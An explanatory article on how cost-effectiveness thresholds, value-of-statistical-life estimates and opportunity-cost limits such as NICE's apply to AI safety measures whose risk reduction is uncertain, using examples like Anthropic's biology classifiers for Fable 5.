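# Cost-effectiveness thresholds for AI safety measures whose effectiveness is uncertain

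## What a cost-effectiveness threshold decides

A cost-effectiveness threshold is the most that a decision-maker will pay for a given reduction in risk. Health services use thresholds to choose which treatments to fund, and safety regulators use them to decide how much protection to require. The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence (AI) safety measures, which can be any actions that make harm less likely or less severe, such as a research programme, a round of testing, a safeguard on a model, a rule for developers or a pause. With AI, though, decision-makers often know roughly what a measure will cost but very little about how much it will reduce risk.

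The AI developer Anthropic faced such a choice in 2026 over its model Claude Fable 5, which its assessments indicated could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company could launch the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and divert them to a less capable model, and set them so broadly that they caught almost every question about biology. Or it could delay the launch by weeks or months until the classifiers were better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose the broad classifiers because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, although it knew they would frustrate people with legitimate questions. The drawbacks of both options were fairly clear, but it was unclear how much the classifiers lowered the chance of a biological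 attack, and Anthropic gave no figure for it.

### The basic rule

One way to settle a choice like this is to put both sides in money. Suppose that a harm has probability p₀ if nobody takes the measure and p₁ if somebody does, that avoiding the harm is worth V, and that the measure costs C. Without the measure the expected loss is p₀V. With it the expected loss is p₁V, plus the cost C. Taking the measure is therefore the better course whenever

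(p₀ − p₁) × V > C

The difference p₀ − p₁ is the measure's effectiveness, and the left-hand side is the maximum acceptable cost, below which the measure is worth taking. Solving the inequality for p₀ − p₁ gives the break-even effectiveness, the smallest effect at which the measure is worth its cost. If the measure also makes the harm smaller, V differs between the two cases and the left-hand side becomes p₀V₀ − p₁V₁.

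A measure that cuts the risk of death from 1.0% to 0.9% for each of one million people saves 1,000 lives in expectation. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), US agencies routinely value a life at around $10 million or more, based on what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. At $10 million per life, the maximum acceptable cost of the measure is $10 billion. This maximum is proportional to the measure's effectiveness, so if an analyst knows only that the measure cuts risk by somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points, the maximum could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion.

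The word "expected" covers two different situations. If the million people face separate, everyday risks, such as road accidents, the measure will prevent close to 1,000 deaths. If they face a single catastrophe that would kill all of them or none, the measure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all of them and otherwise makes no difference. The basic rule gives both measures the same limit, but statisticians can later check whether the money was well spent only if the risks were the everyday kind.

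In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the rule to a package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they suppose that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population would be below 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. Across 330 million Americans, the package saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years,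 to $646 billion. That is the maximum acceptable cost, and it is well above the package's expected cost.

Most of the inputs in this calculation are deliberately cautious and have some outside support, but the assumed effect of 0.1 percentage points has much less support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that match the present evidence about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 percentage points is the better estimate, which would multiply the limit by five. They may well be right. But with the other inputs unchanged, an effect of 0.05 percentage points would lower the limit to $323 billion, and the same package would cost more than that.

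### Absolute and relative reductions

Effectiveness in the basic rule is an absolute reduction, a number of percentage points. People often describe a measure by its relative reduction instead, the share of the existing risk that it removes. Shulman and Thornley give an example of how the two connect. Pandemics about as damaging as Covid-19 have occurred roughly once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year, so a measure that takes 0.2 percentage points off the annual risk has cut it by 20%. The same 20% is worth very different amounts at other starting points. For the million people above, at $10 million a life:

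| Risk of death without the measure | Absolute reduction from a 20% cut | Expected lives saved | Maximum acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 percentage points | 20,000 | $200 billion |
| 1% | 0.2 percentage points | 2,000 | $20 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.002 percentage points | 20 | $200 million |

A developer who reports that a safeguard removes a fifth of some risk has therefore not yet given enough information to price it.

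The reduction also has to be only what this measure adds to what would happen anyway. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explains that the company trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons and uses the classifiers as a second line of defence. The effectiveness of the classifiers is therefore only the reduction in risk they add to that training. Not all of Anthropic's competitors run such classifiers. If a would-be attacker can switch to another capable model, the classifiers reduce the world's risk by less than they reduce the risk from Anthropic's own model.

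### Pricing the harm, or only the measure

The basic rule comes from cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst puts a monetary value on the harm. In cost-effectiveness analysis, only the measure's cost is expressed in money. The analyst divides that cost by the units of benefit, such as lives saved or percentage points of risk removed, and the decision-maker compares the result with a threshold.

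The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing options in detail. It reserves cost-effectiveness analysis for cases where the main benefits have no money value, or where the options are different ways of delivering the same output. It gives national security as its example of a benefit that is generally hard to value in money, so cost-effectiveness analysis could well apply to some work against AI catastrophe.

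Cost per life saved can be used to rank measures, but deciding whether any of them is worth buying requires a threshold. A measure that costs $4 billion and is expected to save 1,000 lives costs $4 million per life, so it passes a threshold of $10 million per life. Cost-benefit analysis that values a life at $10 million also favours the measure, with a net benefit of $6 billion. The two methods can give different answers when the threshold is based instead on what else a fixed budget could buy. A ministry with a fixed budget that could save lives through another programme for $3 million each should reject the measure, even though its benefits exceed its costs, because the same money would save more people in the other programme.

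Governments do not apply these numbers mechanically. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) rejected arbitrary thresholds for the ratio of benefits to costs and added that a ratio below one is not automatically poor value for money, because the ratio includes only what the analyst could put in money. Officials are also supposed to weigh unpriced effects, risks, the burden on the public budget, and who gains and who loses. The corresponding guidance in the United States is the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) records that the office rescinded its 2023 revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

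### What counts as a cost

Money is the simplest form of cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, a small part of their $400 billion. But the UK government instructs its officials to count costs to businesses, households and charities as well as to the public sector. Several costs of AI safety measures would never appear in a budget.

Computing power is one of them. Amodei puts the cost of the biological-weapons classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. A later design needs much less, adding about 1% to the computing power used, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Safety research also needs computing power. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) describes a developer dividing its computing power among customers, research into stronger models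 and research into safety, so that using more for safety leaves less for the other two.

Wrongly refusing requests hurts users. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifiers, and in its tests the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. Anthropic now let the model answer most of the questions the classifiers had caught at launch, including requests to explain symptoms or laboratory results. The model still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and professional drug developers could not use it for their work.

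That last restriction overlaps with delay, where benefits arrive later than they could have. Delay can be the hardest cost to compare with the others, because people may die if a treatment comes a year late. An accurate estimate would then subtract those deaths from the lives the measure saves.

The decision also depends on who pays. Classifiers reduce a company's profit margin but protect everybody, and Amodei worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. A company that counts only its own gains will set a much lower maximum cost than a government that counts the whole population's. Governments face the same problem when a measure also protects other countries. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding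 for a group of countries that share the cost.

### Three unknowns

To apply the basic rule, a decision-maker needs to know how large the risk is, what avoiding it is worth and how much of it the measure removes. Jones multiplies three corresponding quantities to calculate the share of national income worth spending against existential risk from AI, by which he means the risk of human extinction: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life. His trial values are at least 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and at least 180 times a year's consumption for the value of life. He puts question marks on only the first two.

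Estimates of the risk vary widely. Jones starts from 1% over roughly a decade and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Gan's scenario uses a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development runs at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

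The dollar value of a life is less uncertain. The Department of Transportation's range runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million, a factor of less than two and a half. The larger disagreement is about whose lives to count. Shulman and Thornley's risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 expected lives if only Americans count and at least 5 million if everyone does, even excluding future generations.

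Knowing the risk and the value of a life would still give only the most worth spending. A person who values their life at $10 million would pay up to $100,000 to escape a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's average income per person in the United States. But that figure assumes the spending removes the whole risk. Jones therefore says it must be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending, for which he lacks evidence. One of his parameters is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year of national income would eliminate. He draws it uniformly from 0 to 0.99 in his simulations, which assumes almost nothing about its value.

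Engineers can evaluate most safety measures by counting outcomes, such as deaths on roads with and without crash barriers. No global catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's sense has ever happened, so there are no outcomes to compare. Shulman and Thornley estimate the size of the risk from near-misses, statistical extrapolation and technological trends, which may be good enough for a first approximation. Those sources are much less useful for estimating a measure's effectiveness, which is the difference between the probabilities of catastrophe with and without it, because nobody has observed either probability.

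The probability of a rare accident can sometimes be estimated. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published estimates of the probability of catastrophic reactor accidents. Its analysts broke each accident down into smaller failures, gave each failure a probability and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method transfers badly to AI. The method requires a list, made in advance, of the ways a system can fail, and nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk therefore still describes scenarios, with few methods for assigning probabilities to them, which makes it hard to say which countermeasures deserve priority.

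Gan reaches a similar position through economics. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. A short delay to AI development greatly reduces the risk if the research is productive, but meeting the same risk limit could take years if the research is weak. A regulator has to write the rule before finding out which is true.

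## Willingness to pay for a lower risk of death

The $10 million or more that US agencies put on a life is a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are willing to pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the group would pay $10 million in total for one fewer expected death, so its value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is the rate at which people would trade money for a lower risk of death, not a price that anyone has put on their own life or someone else's. It applies to changes in risk about as small as the ones they would be paying for.

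### Where the rate comes from

The rate follows from expected utility, the standard economic model of choice under risk. Suppose that a person has income w and a probability p of dying this year. Income gives them utility u(w) if they live and nothing if they die, so their expected utility is (1 − p)u(w). To find how much income they would trade for a slightly lower p, hold that expression constant while p and w both change:

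dw/dp = u(w) / [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

Here u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. When p is close to zero, the rate is u/u′. Lashkari (2025) uses this form in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. The numerator is the utility a person loses by dying, and dividing by u′ converts that loss into dollars. The rate rises with income because a richer person has more utility to lose and gets less from an extra dollar.

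The factor 1/(1 − p) has only a small effect, even when the background risk of death is as high as 10%. Someone facing that risk would pay about 11% more for the same small reduction than someone facing almost none, because money is worth less to a person who may not live to spend it.

### Wages and surveys

Economists estimate the rate either from behaviour or from surveys. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

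The wage method compares jobs that are alike except for the risk of a fatal accident. If the more dangerous job carries an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and pays $1,000 a year more, its workers are accepting $10 million per statistical life. This figure reflects workers' preferences only if they know the risks and can choose other jobs. Dangerous jobs are also often dirty, tiring or far from home, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra pay is for the danger. People who take such jobs may mind risk less than average, in which case their wages understate what other people would pay to reduce it.

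Most of the deaths in wage data also come from accidents that kill a few people at a time. Both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UK Treasury have at some point recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer, which tend to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same adjustment should apply to deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

Surveys can cover risks that no job carries, but respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state. Their answers also vary too little with the size of the risk reduction. By the formula above, somebody who would pay $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 should pay close to $1,000 for a cut of 1 in 10,000. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys on health risks in 1999 and found that in most of them, stated amounts rose far less than proportionally. Surveys that offer smaller reductions therefore produce higher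 values per life.

### The US figures and the changes of 2025 and 2026

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a central value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department raises this value as prices and real incomes grow, and it was $9.1 million in 2012. Other agencies have used similar values. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, the Department of Health and Human Services about $12.1 million and the EPA about $12.2 million.

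The rules for using this figure have changed more than the figure itself. An executive order from the White House (2025) replaced the 2023 version of Circular A-4, which guides US analysts, with the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists several features of the 2023 text that were lost, including a default discount rate of 2%, weights that count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person, and advice to consider effects on the whole world. The 2003 text uses discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 2% a year, a life saved ten years from now counts for 82% of a life saved today, compared with 51% at 7%. A life saved in fifty years counts for 37% at 2% and 3% at 7%, so at the higher rate, work that would bring benefits only after decades has lost most of its official value.

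In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution, a change it announced in its analysis for a rule on gas turbines. The agency said its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). It will still count the tonnes of pollution avoided, and it left open a return to money values once it trusts the modelling. The same analysis put the cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

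Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. In OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the law professor Richard Revesz called the move extraordinarily unusual. Jeffrey Holmstead, who once ran the EPA's air office, said in the same article that the agency already assesses some hazardous pollutants without dollar values, but that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis needs both costs and benefits in money. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the Clean Air Act mostly requires the agency to set standards without weighing costs against monetised health benefits, so the standards do not depend on these calculations.

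No such statute covers AI safety measures, and their effects are far less certain than those of cleaner air. If an agency left out every benefit it could not model with confidence, the only dollar figure in its analysis of an AI rule might be the cost. Reporting a wide range of values for the benefit would show the same uncertainty without treating the benefit as zero.

### Large risks

Jones calculates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is already more than a year's average income. At the same rate, the payment to avoid a 10% risk would be $1 million, which most people do not have.

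The formula gives a better answer if the analyst applies it to the whole change in risk instead of scaling up the value of a small change. Take a person with an income of $100,000 and the utility function u(w) = 101 − 100,000/w, under which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. At that income, u is 100 and the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The most the person would pay to remove a risk p of death is the sum x that solves u(100,000 − x) = (1 − p) × u(100,000). The least they would accept for taking on that risk is the sum y that solves (1 − p) × u(100,000 + y) = u(100,000).

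| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $1,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,090 | $11,120 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $50,000 | No sum is enough |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $90,900 | No sum is enough |

The three amounts are nearly equal for everyday risks but differ greatly at a 1% risk of death. At that level, it matters whether the public is paying to remove a risk or a developer is asking the public to accept one. Using willingness to pay assumes that people already face the risk, so someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a new one could reasonably prefer the last column.

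These amounts depend on the shape of the utility function. With the function used here, the value of a statistical life rises by about 2% for every 1% rise in income, whereas the studies Lashkari cites estimate a rise of between 0.5% and 1%. With a flatter function that fits the lower end of those estimates, u(w) = 98 + 2√(w/100,000), the person would pay $75,000 to remove a 1% risk and would accept the same risk for about $127,000. Under any utility function, the person can't pay more than they have unless they can borrow.

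*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) builds in this limit by measuring willingness to pay as a share of consumption. It finds a willingness to pay at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. This is well below the ten years of income that simple multiplication would give for the person in the table.

The ordinary value of a statistical life can still be used for most single measures. Multiplying it by the reduction in risk fails when the reduction is large, but a measure that lowers a risk from 10% to 9.9% reduces it by only 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

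### Tiny probabilities

The American judge Richard Posner argued that willingness to pay is also not proportional to risk when the risk is very small. He was considering whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, was worth running if there was a minute chance that it would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) explains his calculation.

Studies of wages gave a value of about $5 million per life, but Posner used $50,000. He reasoned that people might demand an infinite sum to face a 1-in-2 chance of death but nothing to face a minuscule one, so the price falls faster than the probability. He multiplied $50,000 by 6 billion people to get $300 trillion, doubled this as a rough allowance for future lives, and discounted the result to about $500 trillion. At a risk of 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, the expected loss was $500 million.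 Apart from this risk, the accelerator's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million, so including the risk gave a net loss of $100 million.

Johnson objects that a death, such as one from a contaminated peach, is equally bad whether its odds were one in a billion or one in three. On this view, people who demand disproportionately little to accept tiny risks are being irrational, and cost-benefit analysis should correct their mistake instead of copying it. At $5 million per life, the loss of 6 billion people would cost $30 quadrillion, not counting future lives. The same one-in-a-million chance over ten years would then have an expected cost of $30 billion.

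Expected utility supports Johnson's view of tiny risks. In the table, as the risk gets smaller, the amount people pay per unit of risk rises and levels off near $10 million per life rather than falling towards zero. But Johnson's principle goes too far for large risks, where people pay less per unit because they run out of money, which is not irrational. The value of a statistical life can vary with the size of the change in risk even though every death is equally bad, because it measures how much money people will trade for a lower risk, not how bad death is.

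In AI safety, the dispute is mainly about measures with small effects. A measure that lowers each American's risk of death by 0.001 percentage points is worth $100 per person at $10 million per life, or $33 billion for the country. At Posner's $50,000 per life, it is worth 50 cents per person, or $165 million for the country. The discount would therefore rule out many measures that each do a little good, even when they would do a lot of good together. This is a strong practical reason to side with Johnson on this point.

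### Several catastrophes at once

The amounts people would pay for small measures individually can't simply be added up, because the same people have to pay for all of them. Suppose the person in the table faces two dangers, each with a 1% chance of killing them. They would pay up to $50,000 to remove either one, but only about $66,600 to remove both, since every dollar matters more after they have paid for the first. If each remedy costs $40,000, either is worth buying alone, but buying both would cost $80,000, which is more than they would be willing to pay.

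Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck worked out a general version of this in their paper *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). In their model, several kinds of catastrophe can strike at random times, and each destroys a share of everybody's consumption. Let wᵢ be the share of consumption that people would give up permanently to avert catastrophe i alone, and let η, which is above 1, measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. The share w that they would give up to avert a whole set satisfies

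(1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 = Σ [(1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1]

where the sum runs over the catastrophes in the set. With η = 2, each term becomes wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ). If people would give up 20% of consumption to avert one catastrophe, its term is 0.25. Two such catastrophes add up to 0.5, which corresponds to 33% of consumption instead of 40%. Five add up to 1.25, or 56% of consumption instead of 100%.

Suppose that averting each one costs 19% of whatever consumption is left. Averting one alone passes the test, since 19% is less than 20%. Averting two costs 34% and is worth only 33%. A government that tests each project separately and approves both therefore leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. In this example, it is best to avert exactly one.

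The risk of other catastrophes also has an opposite effect on the value of averting one. Willingness to pay is higher when nobody is dealing with the others, because people can then expect to be poorer in future and a further loss would hurt them more. An estimate for AI risk therefore has to include its assumptions about pandemics and nuclear war.

How much this matters depends on cost. Twenty measures that are each worth 0.1% of consumption are together worth 1.96%, close enough to 2% that an analyst can safely evaluate them one by one. A classifier or a testing programme is easily cheap enough to evaluate this way. A long pause in AI development might not be, and a safety programme that took a tenth of national income would not be.

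### Extinction and future generations

The analysis so far counts only what people would pay for their own survival. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and the sum of individual values may be too low or too high. It may be too low because people also care whether their children and friends survive, which private willingness to pay for one's own safety mostly leaves out. It may be too high because an ordinary death causes grief, and after extinction nobody would be left to grieve. The biggest omission is everyone who would have lived later.

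How to count future generations is largely an ethical choice, and the possible answers differ enormously. Posner doubled his total to include them. Johnson calculates that if every future year of life counts in full, extinction costs $3.87 septillion (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros), assuming $129,000 per person per year, a steady population of 6 billion and 5 billion years before the Sun destroys the Earth. Treating the loss as infinite makes the rule useless, because any probability above zero would then justify any cost and a probability of zero would justify none, and no expert can tell those two apart for an exotic risk.

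Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in thinking about the end of the world. Shulman and Thornley are more optimistic because they frame the question differently. A government that gave full weight to future generations could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They propose that governments count the benefits to people now alive in the usual way, and spend only as much as present citizens are willing to pay on projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges.

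*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) reports on three samples from Britain and the United States, with 2,507 participants in all. It finds that people think humanity should prevent extinction, but that most do not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes humanity out but allows it to recover. More participants saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences. This suggests that the public would pay only a modest amount extra for the sake of future generations, and that the amount would depend on how the question was worded.

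### Whose lives, and at what income

Because willingness to pay rises with income, analysts who apply the method literally give poor people's lives a lower value. Within the United States, agencies avoid this by using one average figure for everyone. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission made an exception for children, setting their value at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew that guidance effective February 24, 2026.

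The problem is harder between countries. If the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million in the US, then in a country with a tenth of the income it is $1.4 million if it rises in proportion to income, or about $4.5 million if it rises only half as fast in percentage terms. An AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, and a sum of these values would come mostly from rich countries even though most of the deaths would be elsewhere. That sum may well predict which countries would pay for a measure, but it is a poor guide to how much good the measure would do.

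The 2023 Circular A-4 offered one possible correction by giving a dollar more weight when it went to a poorer person. Viscusi, an economist who reviewed the draft for the government, considered these weights the most problematic part of the new text because they would change the role of benefit-cost analysis altogether. A simpler correction is to use the same value for every life in the world and let governments negotiate who pays. Now that the 2003 version is back in force, US analysts have to focus on US citizens and residents, so official US estimates will leave out most of the people an AI safety measure might save.

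### What the public would pay for lower AI risk

A survey could avoid several of these problems by asking the public how much it would pay for a stated reduction in AI risk. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several have asked which policies people prefer.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Each question offered two approaches to governing the most advanced AI systems. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The rest were unsure. The options carried no price, so somebody who would pay $5 a year for mandatory standards gave the same answer as somebody who would pay $5,000.

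*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) comes closer to measuring a trade-off. It reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents chose between policy packages whose features varied at random. This design lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The experiment covered whether to put innovation or safety first, whether to rely on public oversight or self-regulation, and whether to govern nationally or internationally. A conjoint experiment can produce a willingness to pay if one feature is a cost to the respondent, such as a higher tax, and another is a stated reduction in risk.

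Researchers would need to check whether survey answers are sensitive to the size of the risk reduction. They could ask a random half of the sample how much they would pay to cut their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and ask the other half about a cut of 1 percentage point. If both halves would pay $200 on average, the first answer would imply $200,000 per statistical life and the second $20,000. A government could then justify a threshold ten times higher just by asking about the smaller reduction.

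## Limits based on what else the money could buy

A health service or charity usually runs out of money before it has bought everything that people consider worth its cost. It then needs an opportunity-cost threshold, the price at which the same money would buy as much benefit in its best alternative use. This threshold can be far below what people say the benefit is worth.

Suppose a health service has £90 million a year and can choose among five programmes that cost £30 million each. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, or an equivalent such as two years at half that quality.

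| Programme | Cost per QALY | QALYs from £30 million |
|---|---|---|
| A | £5,000 | 6,000 |
| B | £10,000 | 3,000 |
| C | £15,000 | 2,000 |
| D | £30,000 | 1,000 |
| E | £60,000 | 500 |

If the public values a QALY at £70,000, all five programmes are worth more than they cost. Even E, which costs £30 million, produces benefits worth £35 million. But the service can afford only three, and it gains the most health from A, B and C. Replacing C with D would add 1,000 QALYs and lose 2,000. A new treatment therefore improves health overall only if it costs less than £15,000 per QALY. *Opportunity costs in health care* (Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo, 2023) describes a popular analogy with a full bookshelf, where the opportunity cost of a new book is the best book that no longer fits.

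The limit depends on the budget as well as on the treatments. With £120 million, the service could add D, and the limit would rise to £30,000. A large gap between the limit and the public's £70,000 is a good argument for a bigger budget, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to spend the current one.

The £15,000 and £70,000 in this example are real British figures. The first is the official estimate of what it costs the National Health Service (NHS) to produce one more QALY, and the second is what society is willing to pay for it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) uses both to assess a cut in the rebates that some drug companies pay to the NHS. The cut costs the NHS about £7.5 million over three years. At £15,000 per QALY, patients lose 503 QALYs. Those QALYs are worth £35 million at £70,000 each, so by this reckoning, taking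 £1 from the NHS costs society about £4.70.

### NICE's threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS in England on which new medicines to fund. Until 2026 it generally accepted a medicine that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. Its committees divide a medicine's extra cost by its extra QALYs, both compared with current treatment, so one that costs £12,000 more and adds half a QALY comes to £24,000 per QALY. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE allows £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

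According to NICE's manual, the right limit is the opportunity cost of the programmes that a new treatment displaces. NICE doesn't know the costs and benefits of every competing programme, so it uses a range instead of an exact figure. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the original range came from judgement, partly because nobody had estimated the opportunity cost when NICE began. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, similarly writes in *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* that the range approximated what committees were already accepting in NICE's early years.

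In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000–£35,000, the first change since NICE's creation 26 years earlier. NICE (2025) expected the rise to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommended. In November the ABPI estimated that the change could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026).

The rise was part of a trade deal with the United States. Under the deal, British drug exports enter the US free of tariffs for at least three years, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). In return, the NHS will pay more for new medicines. BMJ Group (2026) puts the commitment at 0.6% of gross domestic product by 2036, up from 0.3%.

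To make the change, the government gave the health secretary the power to set NICE's threshold and dropped the requirement for NICE to consult on any resulting changes to its methods. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76% of the 203 respondents to a consultation opposed dropping this requirement. The government replied that elected ministers should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, OHE, a health-economics research organisation, expresses some sympathy with that view but notes that ministers lack a transparent process for reviewing evidence before they change the threshold.

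The government's argument applies better to a budget than to an opportunity-cost threshold. Ministers can decide how much to spend on medicines and can add enough money that the NHS doesn't have to cut anything else. But if the budget stays the same, patients' losses depend on what the NHS stops doing, and a minister can't change those losses by choosing a different threshold.

### What the NHS gives up

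The best-known estimate of those losses comes from Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the Estimation of the … Cost-Effectiveness Threshold*. They compared local health bodies that spent different amounts, estimated how spending affected deaths from particular diseases, and converted the results into QALYs. Their central estimate, based on 2008 spending, was £12,936 per QALY. The University of York gives a probability of 0.89 that the figure is below £20,000.

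That probability covers only some of the uncertainty. The researchers divided spending into 23 disease areas but could estimate its effect on deaths in only 11, and OHE (2015) criticised the many strong assumptions they needed to fill the gaps. Zamora and Towse's *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists other estimates by overlapping groups of researchers, including an earlier one of £18,317 and later ones from £5,000 to £15,000. All are below even NICE's old range. If the department's £15,000 is right, the NHS loses two QALYs for each one it gains from a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY.

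Cross, Claxton and Hill have applied this reasoning to the whole US deal. They estimate that it will divert £44.7 billion from other NHS care by 2036 unless the government provides extra money, and that this could cause 229,000 additional deaths. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) objects that the estimate leaves out the health that patients gain from the new medicines and assumes that managers will cut services of average value, when they might cut the least useful ones first. The paper also suggests that the method can produce alarming figures for almost any large NHS commitment, because applying it to recent pay rises for resident doctors gives 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

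The death count is seriously flawed because it leaves out the benefits, but this matters less to the threshold. Paying £30,000 per QALY for a medicine reduces health overall whenever the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for less, and all the published estimates of that cost are well below £30,000. The comparison with doctors' pay is less convincing, because pay rises from a fixed budget may also lead to deaths.

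### How NICE treats weak evidence

NICE's range allows committees to approve a medicine with good evidence at a higher cost per QALY than one with weak evidence. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally relies on the cost estimate, and if it rejects the medicine it must explain its doubts about the evidence. Above £25,000, it must explicitly consider how certain the estimate is, along with benefits that QALYs miss and effects on health inequality. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case. Committees may also want more robust evidence when a treatment would use a lot of NHS resources.

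The drug industry complains that committees sometimes count uncertainty twice. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) found that in 56% of appraisals the committee used the lower end of the old range or a limit below £20,000. Suppose a medicine costs £20,000 and probably adds one QALY, but might add only 0.8. A committee that cautiously assumes 0.8 gets a cost of £25,000 per QALY, which is still under £30,000. If the committee also lowers the limit to £20,000 because the benefit is uncertain, the medicine fails, although it would have passed after either adjustment alone. An analyst of AI safety measures could make the same mistake by assuming a pessimistic effectiveness and also demanding an unusually low cost.

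NICE can accept more uncertainty where good evidence is especially hard to produce, as with rare diseases, treatments for children, and innovative or complex technologies. It is more cautious when a company has not produced the best evidence it reasonably could. NICE can also approve a medicine temporarily while researchers collect data that could resolve the uncertainty.

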